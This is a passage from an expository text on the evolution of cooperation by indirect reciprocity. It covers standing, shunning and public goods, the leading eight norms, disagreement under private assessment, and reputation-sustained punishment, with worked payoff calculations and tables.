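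Leimar and Hammerstein criticised image scoring in 2001, and Panchanathan and Boyd's *A tale of two defectors* (2003) shows that it cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once people make errors. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, describes the problem as a dilemma, because withholding help from people with low scores harms one's own reputation, but helping defectors erodes cooperation. In Roberts's model, donors choose whom in their group to help instead of being assigned a recipient, so someone who avoids a defector can help somebody else and keep a good score. Cooperation in this model is almost complete.

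### Standing

Even if donors can't choose whom to help, people can judge a refusal by the standing of the person refused. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* traces this idea to a model by the economist Robert Sugden. In the model, everyone begins in good standing, and people lose it if they fail to help someone in good standing, but not if they fail to help someone in bad standing.

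Under this rule, Ben still loses his standing when he falls ill. When Ada refuses him, she saves 1 and keeps her standing, so Cleo helps her as usual. Ada is now 1 ahead of an unconditional cooperator in the same position instead of 0.9 behind. No one else loses standing because of Ben's accident. If everyone follows the rule and 5 per cent of attempts to help fail, about 95 per cent of people are in good standing at any time, however long the game lasts.

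Bowles and Gintis have doubted that self-interested people could sustain indirect reciprocity, since such people would not refuse a free-rider if refusing damaged their own reputation. This objection is sound for image scoring but doesn't apply to standing, under which a self-interested person refuses free-riders because refusing saves c and brings no later penalty. The same person helps people in good standing in order to receive help later.

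Under this rule, Cleo needs more information than an image scorer, who only has to know that Ada refused. Cleo also has to know that Ada refused Ben and what Ben's standing was at the time, and other people have to agree with her about that standing.

### A hunt followed by mutual aid

On its own, standing explains why people help one another in pairs, and Panchanathan and Boyd use it to explain why people also contribute to a public good.

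Their model has a large population divided at random into groups of n. Each group first has one chance at a collective action, such as a communal hunt. Each member who joins in gives up C, and the other members share a benefit B. The group then plays rounds of mutual aid. In each round, chance makes one member needy, and each of the others can give up c to provide that person with b. Another round follows with probability w, so there are 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. The model includes three strategies:

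- Defectors skip the hunt and never help anyone.
- Unconditional cooperators join the hunt and try to help everyone.
- Shunners join the hunt and try to help people in good standing, but never help anyone in bad standing.

Attempts to help fail at rate e. A member who skips the hunt is in bad standing for life. A member who joins the hunt loses standing by failing to help a needy person in good standing, whether on purpose or by accident, but can recover it by helping in a later round.

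A lone defector among shunners saves C by skipping the hunt but then gets no help from anyone. Whether it gains overall depends on how much mutual aid is worth to a shunner.

In each round, a member has one chance in n of being needy, with n − 1 neighbours who might help. Otherwise the member is one of those neighbours. If everybody helped, each member would therefore gain ((n − 1)/n)(b − c) per round on average. Only a share 1 − e of attempts succeed, so one multiplies by that. Finally, shunners help only people in good standing. That includes everyone who joined the hunt in the first round, but only a share 1 − e of them in later rounds. Added up over the whole game, this is equivalent to (1 − we)/(1 − w) rounds with everybody in good standing. Defectors therefore can't invade if

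((n − 1)/n) × ((1 − e)/(1 − w)) × (b − c) × (1 − we) > C.

Panchanathan and Boyd illustrate their model with n = 100, w = 0.95, e = 0.05, b = 2, c = 1 and C = 5. The left-hand side is then 0.99 × 19 × 1 × 0.9525, or about 17.9. A defector saves 5 but loses about 17.9. Even if mutual aid lasted only six rounds on average instead of twenty, a defector would still lose more than it saved.

These figures are averages, and individual payoffs vary widely. About five people in six are never needy before the game ends, so they only give. The remaining one in six may receive almost 190 in a single round, because 99 neighbours each try to provide 2. Mutual aid in such a large group works like insurance, and defectors lose their cover. In a large population, selection depends on the average payoff, so this variation doesn't affect the result.

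The penalty for skipping the hunt has to be heavier than the penalty for one failure to help. If a single act of help restored a non-contributor's standing, he could skip the hunt, go without help in the first round and then behave like everyone else, saving 5 and losing only about 1.9. Panchanathan and Boyd made bad standing lifelong for non-contributors to simplify the analysis, and say that a temporary penalty would give the same results if it were severe enough.

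### Errors help shunners and hurt punishers

Shunners and unconditional cooperators both join the hunt, and they behave the same way toward anyone in good standing. They differ only when the needy person is in bad standing, which in a population without defectors happens only by accident. The unconditional cooperator then tries to help at a cost of c, while the shunner refuses, keeps c and stays in good standing.

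In every round after the first, the needy person has a chance e of being in bad standing. Since a share w of all rounds comes after the first, a shunner saves an average of wec per round, which is 0.95 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0475 with the values above. Panchanathan and Boyd give wec > 0 as the condition for shunners to resist unconditional cooperators. The full difference in payoff per round is slightly smaller, because some of the cooperator's attempts to help would have failed anyway and members have nobody to help when they are the needy one. Over an average game of twenty rounds, the full difference is about 0.9.

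Accidents have the opposite effect on a punisher, who loses ke compared with an unconditional cooperator. The table compares a punisher with k = 0.5 to a shunner with the values above.

| Error rate | Value of mutual aid to a shunner, whole game | Shunner's lead over an unconditional cooperator, per round | Punisher's lead over an unconditional cooperator, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 0 | 0 |
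| 1% | 19.4 | 0.009 | −0.005 |
| 5% | 17.9 | 0.045 | −0.025 |
| 20% | 12.8 | 0.150 | −0.100 |

A high enough error rate would make mutual aid worth less than what people give up to hunt, but much lower rates protect shunners from the people who would otherwise replace them. In the top row, where nobody makes mistakes, both sanctioning strategies do as well as unconditional cooperation, so drift can remove either. In every other row, selection favors shunners and acts against punishers.

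With a baseline fitness of 100 and B at 10, a shunner's total fitness is about 123, and a lead of 0.9 is about 0.7 per cent of that. This lead is large enough for selection to outweigh drift in any population larger than about 140. The punishers' handicap is much smaller, so the threshold for them is about 4,000. The thresholds differ partly because shunners have twenty rounds in which to save, whereas the punishers played one.

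Everyone in the model knows when a failure to help was an accident, and shunners refuse to help the person anyway. Punishers benefit from forgiving such accidents, but if shunners excused sickness and injury, nobody who had joined the hunt would be in bad standing, and shunners would lose their advantage over unconditional cooperators.

A small, steady inflow of defectors can replace that strictness. Unconditional cooperators keep trying to help defectors, while shunners don't. If defectors make up 1 per cent of the population, this difference adds about 0.19 to the shunners' lead over a whole game. Each time defectors fail to invade, shunners therefore become slightly more common relative to unconditional cooperators, whereas punishers become slightly less common.

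Panchanathan and Boyd acknowledge that the group loses when an individual withholds aid as a sanction. A population of shunners gains 17.9 per head from mutual aid, while a population of unconditional cooperators would gain 18.8, because it would also help people who had lost their standing by accident.

### Members who join the hunt and then help nobody

In 2005 Fowler objected in *Nature* that Panchanathan and Boyd had left out an important type, people who join the hunt and accept aid but never give any. Fowler regarded them as the real second-order free-riders and argued that cooperation would break down once they appeared. Panchanathan and Boyd replied that their reputation rule already deals with such people, because anyone who fails to help a person in good standing loses standing and then receives no help.

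Under the original rules, and with the same values as before, we can calculate what a single member who joins the hunt but never helps would gain in a population of shunners. He starts in good standing because he joined the hunt, and he has a one in a hundred chance of being the needy member in the first round. If he is, each of his 99 neighbours provides him with a benefit of 2 with probability 0.95, so his expected gain in that round is 0.99 × 0.95 × 2, or about 1.9. Unless he was the needy member, he loses his good standing in that round by refusing someone in good standing, and he never regains it because he never helps. The later rounds therefore add only about 0.02 to his expected gain.

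| Strategy among shunners | Given up for the hunt | Gained from mutual aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shunner | 5 | 17.9 | 12.9 |
| Defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joins the hunt, never helps | 5 | 1.9 | −3.1 |

Fowler's free-rider does worse than the plain defector because he gives up some payoff to join the hunt and then forfeits what he gained by joining. A more cautious free-rider who refused help only occasionally would still lose by each refusal of a person in good standing, because it saves him 1 but reduces the help he can expect in the next round by about 1.8.

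The objection would succeed if joining the hunt guaranteed good standing for life, because a member who never helped would then collect about 37.6 from mutual aid, while a shunner would net 18.8. The model therefore depends on people keeping track of both who joined the hunt and who has helped since. With both records, the original analysis's conclusion holds even though it left out the member who never helps.

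### Harmful customs and the problem of getting started

The benefit of the hunt, B, does not appear in the condition for keeping out defectors. Shunners would be just as stable if the hunt produced nothing, because people join it to stay eligible for mutual aid. With the values above, a group could enforce any custom that costs each member less than 17.9, including one that harms everybody, as Panchanathan and Boyd acknowledge. As with Boyd and Richerson's punishment of non-punishers, stability alone doesn't explain why people so often enforce useful customs.

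Defection is stable as well. A lone shunner among defectors gives up 5 for the hunt and gets nothing back. Mutual aid is worth 17.9 multiplied by the shunners' share of the population, so shunners do better than defectors only when they make up more than about 28 per cent of it.

Shunners can become established more easily when they live near one another. If a rare shunner has an extra chance r of finding another shunner in each place in its group, it gains r(B + 17.9) on average. With B at 10, it can invade a population of defectors if r is above 18 per cent. When mutual aid lasts a hundred rounds on average instead of twenty, an r of 5 per cent is enough. Longer relationships and a little kinship reinforce each other's effects, and once shunners are common, a few defectors cannot displace them. Robert Axelrod and W. D. Hamilton had found the same pattern in direct reciprocity and compared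 it to a ratchet.

Panchanathan and Boyd think mutual aid and collective hunting are unlikely to have evolved together, and that people probably began helping one another when sick or hungry before they hunted as a group. They therefore add a fourth strategy, Reciprocator. Its players give mutual aid by the rule of standing, but they don't join the hunt or consider who did when deciding whom to help.

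A shunner who appears among reciprocators joins the hunt alone, regards all the others as free-riders, and refuses to help when one of them is in need. The reciprocators consider that person to be in good standing, so they stop helping the shunner. In Panchanathan and Boyd's words, the disagreement has "driven a moral wedge into the community". In a large group without errors, the shunner gives up 5 for the hunt and gains an average of 2 from the first round, while each reciprocator gains 20.

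More rounds of mutual aid now make it harder for rare shunners to invade, because a shunner has more to lose by falling out with his neighbours. Kinship helps much less than it did against defectors. In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, each hunter gives up only 1 and provides the others with 10. Even so, rare shunners with an r of 25 per cent, the relatedness of half-siblings, can invade only if mutual aid lasts fewer than about ten rounds on average. A few people who want to replace one established collective action with another, such as forest clearing with forest preservation, face the same difficulty.

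Panchanathan and Boyd explain the transition by several processes that could move a group from one stable state to another. Random fluctuations tend to carry a group towards the state that can be reached from the wider range of starting points, which is shunning if the hunt benefits the group. Shunning may also spread if groups of shunners win conflicts with other groups, or if their neighbours copy them because they are prosperous.

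This theory also relies on competition between groups, but less than the defence of strong reciprocity does. Once shunners are common in a group, other strategies don't displace them, so competition only has to make them common, and groups don't have to keep replacing one another after that.

### The leading eight

Standing is one of many rules by which people could judge each other. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) describes a social norm as an assessment rule, which determines people's reputations from what they did and to whom, and an action rule, which determines whom they help. Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined every norm of a simple kind in papers from 2004 and 2006.

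The model has only two reputations, good and bad, and everybody agrees on who has which. An assessment rule can depend on the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and whether the donor helped. That makes eight possible situations, each of which can leave the donor good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. An action rule specifies whether to help for each of the four combinations of donor and recipient reputations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 action rules. A norm consists of one assessment rule and one action rule, which gives 256 × 16 = 4,096 norms.

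Eight of these stood out, and theorists call them the leading eight. According to *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, they achieve full cooperation as error rates approach zero. They are also strict equilibria, so a person who alone departs from the norm does worse than those who keep to it. The table gives their rules for judging a donor.

| Donor | Recipient | Donor who helps becomes | Donor who refuses becomes |
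|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Good or bad | Good |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Good or bad | Good or bad |

All eight rules agree on five entries. Helping a good person always earns a good reputation, even for someone who was bad before, so people can make amends. Refusing to help a good person always earns a bad one. A good person who refuses to help a bad one stays good, which is the protection Ada needed. Each of the other three entries can be either good or bad, which produces the eight different rules.

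Image scoring agrees with the leading eight on four of the five fixed entries. It differs only in counting a good person as bad for refusing to help a bad one. That difference is enough to leave refusers worse off instead of better off, and to let unconditional cooperators displace them.

Under the action rules matched to the eight norms, everyone helps good recipients, and good donors refuse to help bad ones. A bad donor who meets a bad recipient also refuses under six of the norms. Under the other two, the bad donor helps, because only helping would restore their reputation.

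Under four of the eight rules, a good person who helps a bad one keeps a good reputation, so an unconditional cooperator who does this loses only c, as in Panchanathan and Boyd's model. Under the other four, the helper gets a bad reputation. One of these is stern judging, under which a donor becomes good by helping the good or refusing the bad, and becomes bad by doing the opposite. If b = 2, c = 1 and play has a 95 per cent chance of continuing, an unconditional cooperator who helps a bad person under such a rule loses 1 immediately and help worth 1.9 in the next round. He ends up 2.9 behind a person who refuses, compared with 1 under the milder rules.

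## When the reputation system itself is open to free-riding or disagreement

Panchanathan and Boyd's shunners have an advantage over unconditional cooperators only if everyone agrees about who is in bad standing and finding this out takes no effort. If either assumption fails, people who leave it to others to track reputations or to refuse help to those in bad standing can become more common again.

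### People who help everyone

A good person who helps a bad one keeps a good reputation under four of the leading eight norms but loses it under the other four, which are stricter. If everyone agrees about reputations, unconditional cooperators are at a disadvantage under both kinds of norm whenever somebody is in bad standing. Without accidents or defectors, though, they can spread by drift even under the strictest norm.

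The strict norms work badly when people disagree about who is good, even though they seem to offer better protection. *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* (Okada, 2020) describes three dilemmas, each of which arises from solving the one before. The first is the temptation to defect. The second is that image scoring harms the reputation of people who refuse to help defectors. The third comes from standing, which excuses refusing to help a bad person. An observer who thinks well of that person will still see the refusal as unjustified.

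Okada compared 256 rules for judging donors. Under each rule, an observer rates the donor good, rates the donor bad, keeps the existing rating or reverses it, depending on whether the donor helped and how the observer rates the recipient. Observers don't share their ratings. When b is 1.2 times c, only two of the rules sustain cooperation. Both rate a donor good for refusing to help someone the observer rates bad, and neither lowers a donor's rating for helping such a person. The more lenient of the two is simple standing, which rates a donor bad only for refusing to help someone the observer rates good.

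This leniency lets unconditional cooperators in. Let z be the share of discriminators, who help only people they think well of, and let g₁ and g₂ be the chances that a discriminator thinks well of an unconditional cooperator and of another discriminator. If g is the average over everyone, unconditional cooperators are ahead of discriminators by

bz(g₁ − g₂) − c(1 − g).

The first term is the extra help that cooperators receive because they never refuse anyone, which leaves no refusals to misread. The second is what discriminators save by refusing to help. For example, let b = 2 and c = 1, and suppose discriminators use simple standing and misjudge 2 per cent of the time. These mistakes lead to further disagreements, until 12.5 per cent of discriminators' opinions of one another are bad, but they still think well of an unconditional cooperator 98 per cent of the time.

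| Population | Discriminator earns | Unconditional cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all discriminators | 0.875 | 0.960 | 0.280 |
| 55% discriminators, 45% unconditional cooperators | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.969 |

Unconditional cooperators spread until they make up about 45 per cent of the population. Above that share, there are too few discriminators for a slightly better reputation to bring much benefit, so discriminators do better and the population returns to the 45 per cent mixture. Second-order free-riders therefore persist without letting defectors spread, and everyone gets a higher payoff than in a population of discriminators alone. The mixture only narrowly keeps defectors out, though, since their payoff is just 0.009 lower.

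Okada also found rules that keep unconditional cooperators out. Under these rules, an observer who sees someone refuse to help a good person leaves the refuser's rating unchanged, whether it was good or bad. These rules require b to be at least about twice c, and they lead to cooperation from a smaller range of starting mixtures. Okada tested both kinds of rule only against unconditional cooperators and defectors.

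### The cost of keeping watch

Indirect reciprocity requires someone to find out who refused to help whom, and remember it. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, model this effort as a fee, m, that maintains a shared list of reputations. Evaders are discriminators who use the list but don't pay. They give and receive as much help as payers, so their payoff is always higher by m, however small m is. With m = 0.01, payers would fall from 99 to 50 per cent of discriminators in about 460 of the time units used earlier for punishers. Without payers there is no list, and cooperation collapses. Suzuki and Kimura had reached the same conclusion in 2013.

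This problem is in one respect worse than the one punishers face, because a punisher loses payoff only when there is somebody to punish, while a watcher loses m even when everyone behaves well. In the earlier example with 5 per cent errors, punishers' payoff was 0.025 below that of unconditional cooperators, so watching is a larger disadvantage than punishing if m is above 0.025.

Evaders need a list that someone else maintains. Where people rely on what they see for themselves, someone who stops watching no longer knows whom to refuse, and may help everyone. A shunner's advantage over an unconditional cooperator shrinks as accidents become rarer, so watching is least worthwhile where people cooperate most reliably. If watching lowers the shunner's payoff by more than this advantage, unconditional cooperators do better.

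Observers could save effort by judging fewer interactions. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) proposes that they use image scoring when the recipient has a good image and otherwise don't judge the donor, so that refusing to help a bad person leaves the refuser's image intact. But people can cheat safely if nobody is looking. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013), in *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, find that an honest population resists occasional cheats if the chance of discovery times the benefit of help exceeds its cost. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule for kin selection, with the chance of discovery in place of relatedness. If the benefit is twice the cost, people would have to discover more than half of all cheating.

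Sasaki and colleagues' own remedy is to collect the fee before anyone gives help. People who don't pay get a "nasty" label, and discriminators help only those who are both good and not nasty. Evaders, unconditional cooperators and defectors all fail to pay, so discriminators refuse all three. If attempts to help fail at rate e, a share 1/(1 + e) of payers is in good standing at any time. A population of payers is therefore stable when

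(b − c)(1 − e)/(1 + e) > m.

With b = 2, c = 1 and e = 0.05, the fee can be as high as 0.90. In Sasaki and colleagues' own example, with b = 1.5, c = 1, e = 0.01 and m = 0.3, payers take over in about 61.5 per cent of all possible starting mixtures.

This does move the problem up one level, because a new kind of second-order free-rider pays the fee but still helps evaders who have a good image. When everybody pays, there are no evaders to refuse, so this type can spread by drift. But if people sometimes miss a payment by accident, those who refuse to help them save c compared with those who help. Sasaki and colleagues report preliminary results in which such errors give the stricter payers an advantage. The new problem is therefore milder than the second-order problem of punishment, because enforcing the fee saves the enforcer something.

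The remedy also requires someone to keep accounts, and the basic model assumes this person never makes mistakes. A foraging band has no treasury, but Sasaki and colleagues point out that the fee works like the hunt in Panchanathan and Boyd's model.

### One refusal and three observers

Ben, from the earlier example, fell ill and failed to bring food to a neighbour. Ada and Cleo know about it and think badly of him, but Dan and Eve haven't heard and still think well of him. Ada now refuses to help Ben while Cleo, Dan and Eve watch. Later Dan refuses to help Ada, but Cleo helps her.

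| | Cleo's view | Dan's view | Eve's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Bad | Good | Good |
| Ada, after refusing Ben | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Dan, after refusing Ada | Bad | – | Good |
| Cleo, after helping Ada (simple standing) | – | Good | Good |
| Cleo, after helping Ada (stern judging) | – | Bad | Bad |

All four follow the same rule, and nobody has misread what anyone did. Still, a single gap in what Dan and Eve know has led them to judge Ada bad, and Cleo to judge Dan bad. Under stern judging, it also leads Dan and Eve to judge Cleo bad.

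Suppose Ada is equally likely to need help from any of the three, and help next round is worth 1.9 to her on average, as before. Refusing Ben saves her 1 and leaves her a one-in-three chance of being helped, for a total of 1.63. Under simple standing, helping Ben would have kept her good name with all three and left her with 1.9. If only one of the three had disagreed with her about Ben, refusing would have left her with 2.27.

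*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested the leading eight strategies under those conditions. Most of them failed to evolve, and those that did could not sustain full cooperation. Stern judging does especially badly. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) shows that mistakes accumulate under it until half the population thinks well of any given person, so cooperators have no better reputation than defectors.

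### When opinions are independent

Murase and Hilbe (2024) prove in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable in a uniform population if people's opinions are statistically independent. If Ada's opinion of Ben tells her nothing about what an observer thinks of him, she can't know which of her refusals will look justified. The observer sees someone who helps a certain share of the time, apparently at random. Each extra act of help therefore earns Ada the same average return, whoever receives it. She does best to help everyone if that return is greater than c, and nobody if it is smaller. If it equals c, all strategies do equally well and any of them can spread by drift.

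In the top row of the payoff table for discriminators, for example, helping nobody earns 0.28 and helping everybody earns 0.96. The discriminators help 87.5 per cent of the time and earn 0.875, which is exactly 87.5 per cent of the way from 0.28 to 0.96.

Some agreement is therefore necessary, and Murase and Hilbe's equations specify how much. Let s be the chance that an observer thinks well of a person Ada thinks well of, and d the chance that an observer thinks well of a person she thinks badly of. Under simple standing, if mistakes in judging are rare, Ada does best to help the first and refuse the second when

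d < c/b < s.

Refusing someone she dislikes saves c, but with probability d she loses a later benefit of b. When opinions are independent, d and s are equal, so no values of b and c satisfy the condition. When everyone agrees, d is 0 and s is 1, so any b greater than c satisfies it.

If everybody watches every act but judges it alone, s is close to 1 and d is about one half. Ada has misjudged about half of the people she thinks badly of, and others still think well of that half. Simple standing is then stable only if b is between one and two times c. A higher b usually favours cooperation, but it also makes a good name more valuable. Above the upper limit, people do better to help everyone than to risk a refusal that others misread.

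Fujimoto and Ohtsuki find that simple standing is stable over a wider range of b/c when it competes with the fifteen other rules that consider only the donor's act and the recipient's reputation. With one judgement in ten mistaken, it is evolutionarily stable when b is three times c, but not when b is 1.1 or 20 times c. At 20 times, people who rate everyone good displace it. Because these people also make mistakes, they occasionally refuse to help someone, which makes them weaker rivals than people who always cooperate.

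The proof for independent opinions applies to populations with at most two strategies. It doesn't rule out a stable mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators like the one above, but Murase and Hilbe say that nobody knows whether such mixtures would resist a wider range of invaders.

### Repairs

People can reduce disagreement by talking. In a gossip model that Kawakatsu and colleagues published in 2024, and that Murase and Hilbe reanalyse, people observe others separately and then repeatedly adopt one another's opinions. If one person thinks well of somebody, the chance that a second person thinks badly of them is (1 − h)exp(−τ), where h is the share of good opinions and τ measures how long people gossip. With b = 2, c = 1 and 2 per cent of judgements mistaken, stern judging becomes stable once τ exceeds about 0.32. At that threshold, gossip removes 27 per cent of the disagreement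 that independent opinions would produce. The share of good opinions rises from 50 per cent without gossip to 67 per cent at the threshold and 94 per cent when τ is 1.

Gossip helps less if people talk only within their own circle. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) divides a population into groups that agree internally but not with each other. As the number of groups grows, stern judging can lose its ability to keep out defectors, whereas simple standing keeps them out however many groups there are. Murase and Hilbe point out that spreading opinions may itself take effort. If so, people could leave gossiping to others, just as they can leave others to watch how people behave.

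Other solutions make each person's judgement depend less on any single event. *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) models people who combine several observations of someone and tolerate an occasional bad act. If one observation in fifty is wrong, two independent observations are both wrong only one time in 2,500, so observers come to agree without talking to each other.

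*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaces the two labels with scores from −5 to 5, which rise or fall by one after each observed act. Anyone at zero or above counts as good. In the simulations, 50 people observe 90 per cent of interactions and misperceive 5 per cent of what they observe, with b = 5 and c = 1. Four of the leading eight norms now do well. Three of them prevail more than 80 per cent of the time, and cooperation under these three stays above 80 per cent even when observers misperceive one act in ten. With too many possible scores, mistaken ones are slow to correct, so an intermediate number works best.

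The leading eight leave open whether a bad person who refuses to help another bad person becomes good. Under all four successful norms, that person does not become good, which stops defectors from clearing their names by refusing each other. Simple standing and stern judging do allow this, and neither does well in these simulations. Panchanathan and Boyd's version of standing does not allow it, because only helping restores a lost reputation. Unconditional cooperators remain nearly neutral against the successful norms, so they can still replace the discriminators by drift. Cooperation persists mainly because these norms can invade again after defectors take over.

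Observers may also learn about a recipient from how others treat them. In a model by Tham and colleagues, observers update their opinion of both people in an interaction (Kobe University, 2026). Under the simplest rule, anyone who receives help is then seen as good and anyone who is refused is seen as bad. In the example above, Dan and Eve would have thought badly of Ben after seeing Ada refuse him, and would have agreed with her from then on. Of more than a million combinations of norms, 61 were both stable and highly cooperative, and in all 61, observers updated the recipient's reputation in some way. Tham warns that judging recipients this way could lead to exclusion or bullying, since people would turn against someone merely because others had.

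People may also rely partly on their own dealings with someone. *Reputation or personal experience?* describes simulations in which a tolerant combination of personal experience and reputation sustained cooperation under more norms than reputation alone, especially when errors were common. *A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar combination, in which people judge friends by what they have seen and strangers by public reputation.

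None of these repairs helps if people agree on the facts but disagree about which group deserves loyalty. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024) extends Panchanathan and Boyd's model to people who belong to a small group within a larger one. A man who gives everything to his clan may look generous to his relatives but selfish to the rest of the village. Reputation within the small group can then undermine cooperation in the large one, even when large-scale cooperation could make everyone better off.

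### When refusing is safe

Refusal protects cooperation without a serious second-order problem under these conditions:

- Observers take account of the standing of the person refused, and a defector cannot regain a good name by refusing other defectors.
- Accidents or newcomers keep a few people in bad standing, so that refusers save something that unconditional cooperators don't.
- Watching takes less out of a refuser's payoff than refusing saves, or the group refuses help to those who don't share the burden.
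- Witnesses see enough of what people do to make cheating unprofitable.
- Observers mostly agree about whom to refuse. Under simple standing, the share who think well of a person refused must be below c/b.
- People judge one another by their conduct towards the same group.

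## Whether reputation can sustain costly punishment as well as refusal

Someone who refuses to help is safe if refusing doesn't damage his reputation. A strong reciprocator gives up k to punish, so he would be safe only if punishing improved his reputation and that improvement were worth more than k.

### The value of a good name

In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) calculate the value of a good reputation in a large population that plays the donation game indefinitely. In each round, a randomly chosen donor helps, refuses to help or punishes a randomly chosen recipient. Everyone then assigns the donor the same reputation, either good or bad.

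Let V be how much more a person with a good name can expect to gain, over the whole future, than an otherwise identical person with a bad one. V is finite even though the game never ends, because people keep rating one another afresh and the two eventually have the same prospects. In general,

V = D/(1 − r),

where D is the difference in what the two gain over one turn as recipient and one turn as donor. The other term, r, is how much likelier the person with the good name is to have a good name after the next turn as donor. If people find it hard to recover from a bad name, r is large and so is V.

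Under the simplest norms, a donor's new reputation depends only on what he did and on the recipient's reputation, so r is zero. A reputation then lasts until the person's next turn as donor, and on average he is a recipient once before that. If donors help good people and refuse bad ones, a good recipient gains b and a bad one gains nothing, so V = b. If donors punish bad people, a bad recipient also loses p, so V = b + p. With b = 2, c = 1, k = 0.5 and p = 4, a good reputation is worth 2 among refusers and 6 among punishers.

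### A shield for refusers, a reward for punishers

Suppose Ada is the donor and Ben, who has a bad name, is the recipient. Write g(help), g(refuse) and g(punish) for the chance that Ada has a good name after each act. Her prospects are:

- if she helps: −c + g(help)V
- if she refuses: g(refuse)V
- if she punishes: −k + g(punish)V

Refusing is therefore her best choice if

[g(help) − g(refuse)]V < c and [g(punish) − g(refuse)]V < k.

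Punishing is her best choice if

[g(punish) − g(refuse)]V > k and [g(punish) − g(help)]V > k − c.

If observers rate all three acts alike, the conditions for refusing become 0 < c and 0 < k, which always hold, but the first condition for punishing becomes 0 > k, which never holds. So a reputation shield is enough to protect refusers, while punishers need a reputational reward.

In a population of refusers, where V is 2, refusing Ben remains Ada's best choice even if it hurts her reputation, as long as her chance of a good name is less than 50 percentage points below a helper's and less than 25 points below a punisher's. In a population of punishers, where V is 6, punishing Ben is better for her than refusing him only if it raises her chance of a good name by more than 8.3 points.

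In the donation game, a strong reciprocator's most dangerous rival is now someone who helps good people and refuses bad ones but never punishes. Nobody can do this in the public goods game on its own. With Ben, this second-order free-rider loses nothing, because he saves the cost of helping as well as the cost of punishing. A punisher loses 0.5, but still does better than an unconditional cooperator, who would help Ben and lose 1, even if observers think equally well of both.

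If the reward is worth exactly k, punishing and refusing do equally well, and drift can replace one with the other. Glynatsi and colleagues found norms that make helping and refusing tie in this way in every situation. Under one such norm, with b = 2, c = 1 and no errors, people who help always get a good reputation and people who refuse get one half the time. Every mixture of helping and refusing then earns the same payoff, so selection does not prevent one mixture from replacing another.

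### Norms that reward punishment

When a reputation can only be good or bad and observers follow a fixed rule, they can reward Ada for punishing Ben only by giving her a good reputation if she punishes him and a bad one if she just refuses to help him. Glynatsi and colleagues derive every fixed rule of this kind that is evolutionarily stable and leads to full cooperation as errors become rare. These rules fall into six classes.

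| What a good donor does to a bad recipient | How a bad donor who meets a good recipient regains a good name | Condition for stability |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Helps | b > c |
| Punishes | Helps | b + p > c and b + p > k |
| Refuses | Refuses | b > 2c |
| Punishes | Refuses | b + p > 2c and b + p > c + k |
| Refuses | Punishes | b > 2c − k |
| Punishes | Punishes | b + p > 2c − k and b + p > c |

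The first row contains the leading eight. In the third and fourth rows, people with a bad name recover it without helping anybody, so free-riding is a milder offence and cooperation needs a larger benefit. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that punishing might serve as a costly apology in the last two rows, but it also takes p from a recipient who has done nothing wrong, and it is hard to think of a custom that works this way.

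A strong reciprocator fits most naturally in the second row. In earlier models, people had to punish non-punishers, then those who failed to punish non-punishers, and so on without end. The norms in this row avoid that because a single rule about reputations covers every level. If Ada refuses Ben when she should have punished him, she saves 0.5 and gets a bad name. Cleo, the next donor she meets, then has the same reason to punish her that she had to punish Ben, so Ada misses out on 2 and loses 4.

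That rule requires observers to condemn Ada for something that all of the leading eight norms excuse, and the framework does not explain why they would. It tests rare mutants who act differently, but not mutants who judge differently, because one person's opinion cannot change a reputation on which the whole population agrees. Ozaki and Ihara take up this question in *Coevolution of Third-Party Punishment and Punishment Reputation Dependency* by modelling the willingness to punish together with the tendency to think well of punishers. They note that the evolutionary origin of that tendency is unclear. Experiments can test whether people do admire punishers more than refusers.

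### Stable but wasteful

Ohtsuki and colleagues had already shown in 2009 that reputation can stabilise costly punishment, but argued that populations seldom benefit from it. They considered every rule that judges a donor by the act and the recipient's reputation. Three acts and two reputations make six cases, each judged good or bad, so there are 2⁶ = 64 rules. They combined each rule with nine ways of acting. When punishing takes less from the donor than helping does, four of the 64 rules support refusers and two support punishers. When it takes more, the numbers are eight and two.

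The difference arises because a donor can do better by punishing a good person than by helping, if k is smaller than c and he keeps his own good name. Rules that allow this cannot sustain cooperation.

In the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, everybody adopts the same wrong opinion of a donor with probability μ. They measure the reliability of reputations by q = 1 − 2μ, which is 1 if all reputations are correct and 0 if they are random. Refusers are stable if qb > c, and punishers are stable if q(b + p) is greater than both c and k. With the values above, refusers are stable if q is above 0.5, and punishers are stable if q is above about 0.17. Punishment can therefore keep people cooperating when reputations are too unreliable for refusal to work.

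Unreliable reputations also mean that punishers are often punishing the wrong people. In a stable population everyone follows the norm, so the share μ who have a bad name at any time have done nothing to deserve it. Refusers withhold help from them, and earn on average

(1 − μ)(b − c).

Punishers earn

(1 − μ)(b − c) − μ(k + p),

because each mistaken punishment takes k from one person and p from another.

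| Reliability q | People with an undeserved bad name | Average payoff among refusers | Average payoff among punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.80 | −0.10 |
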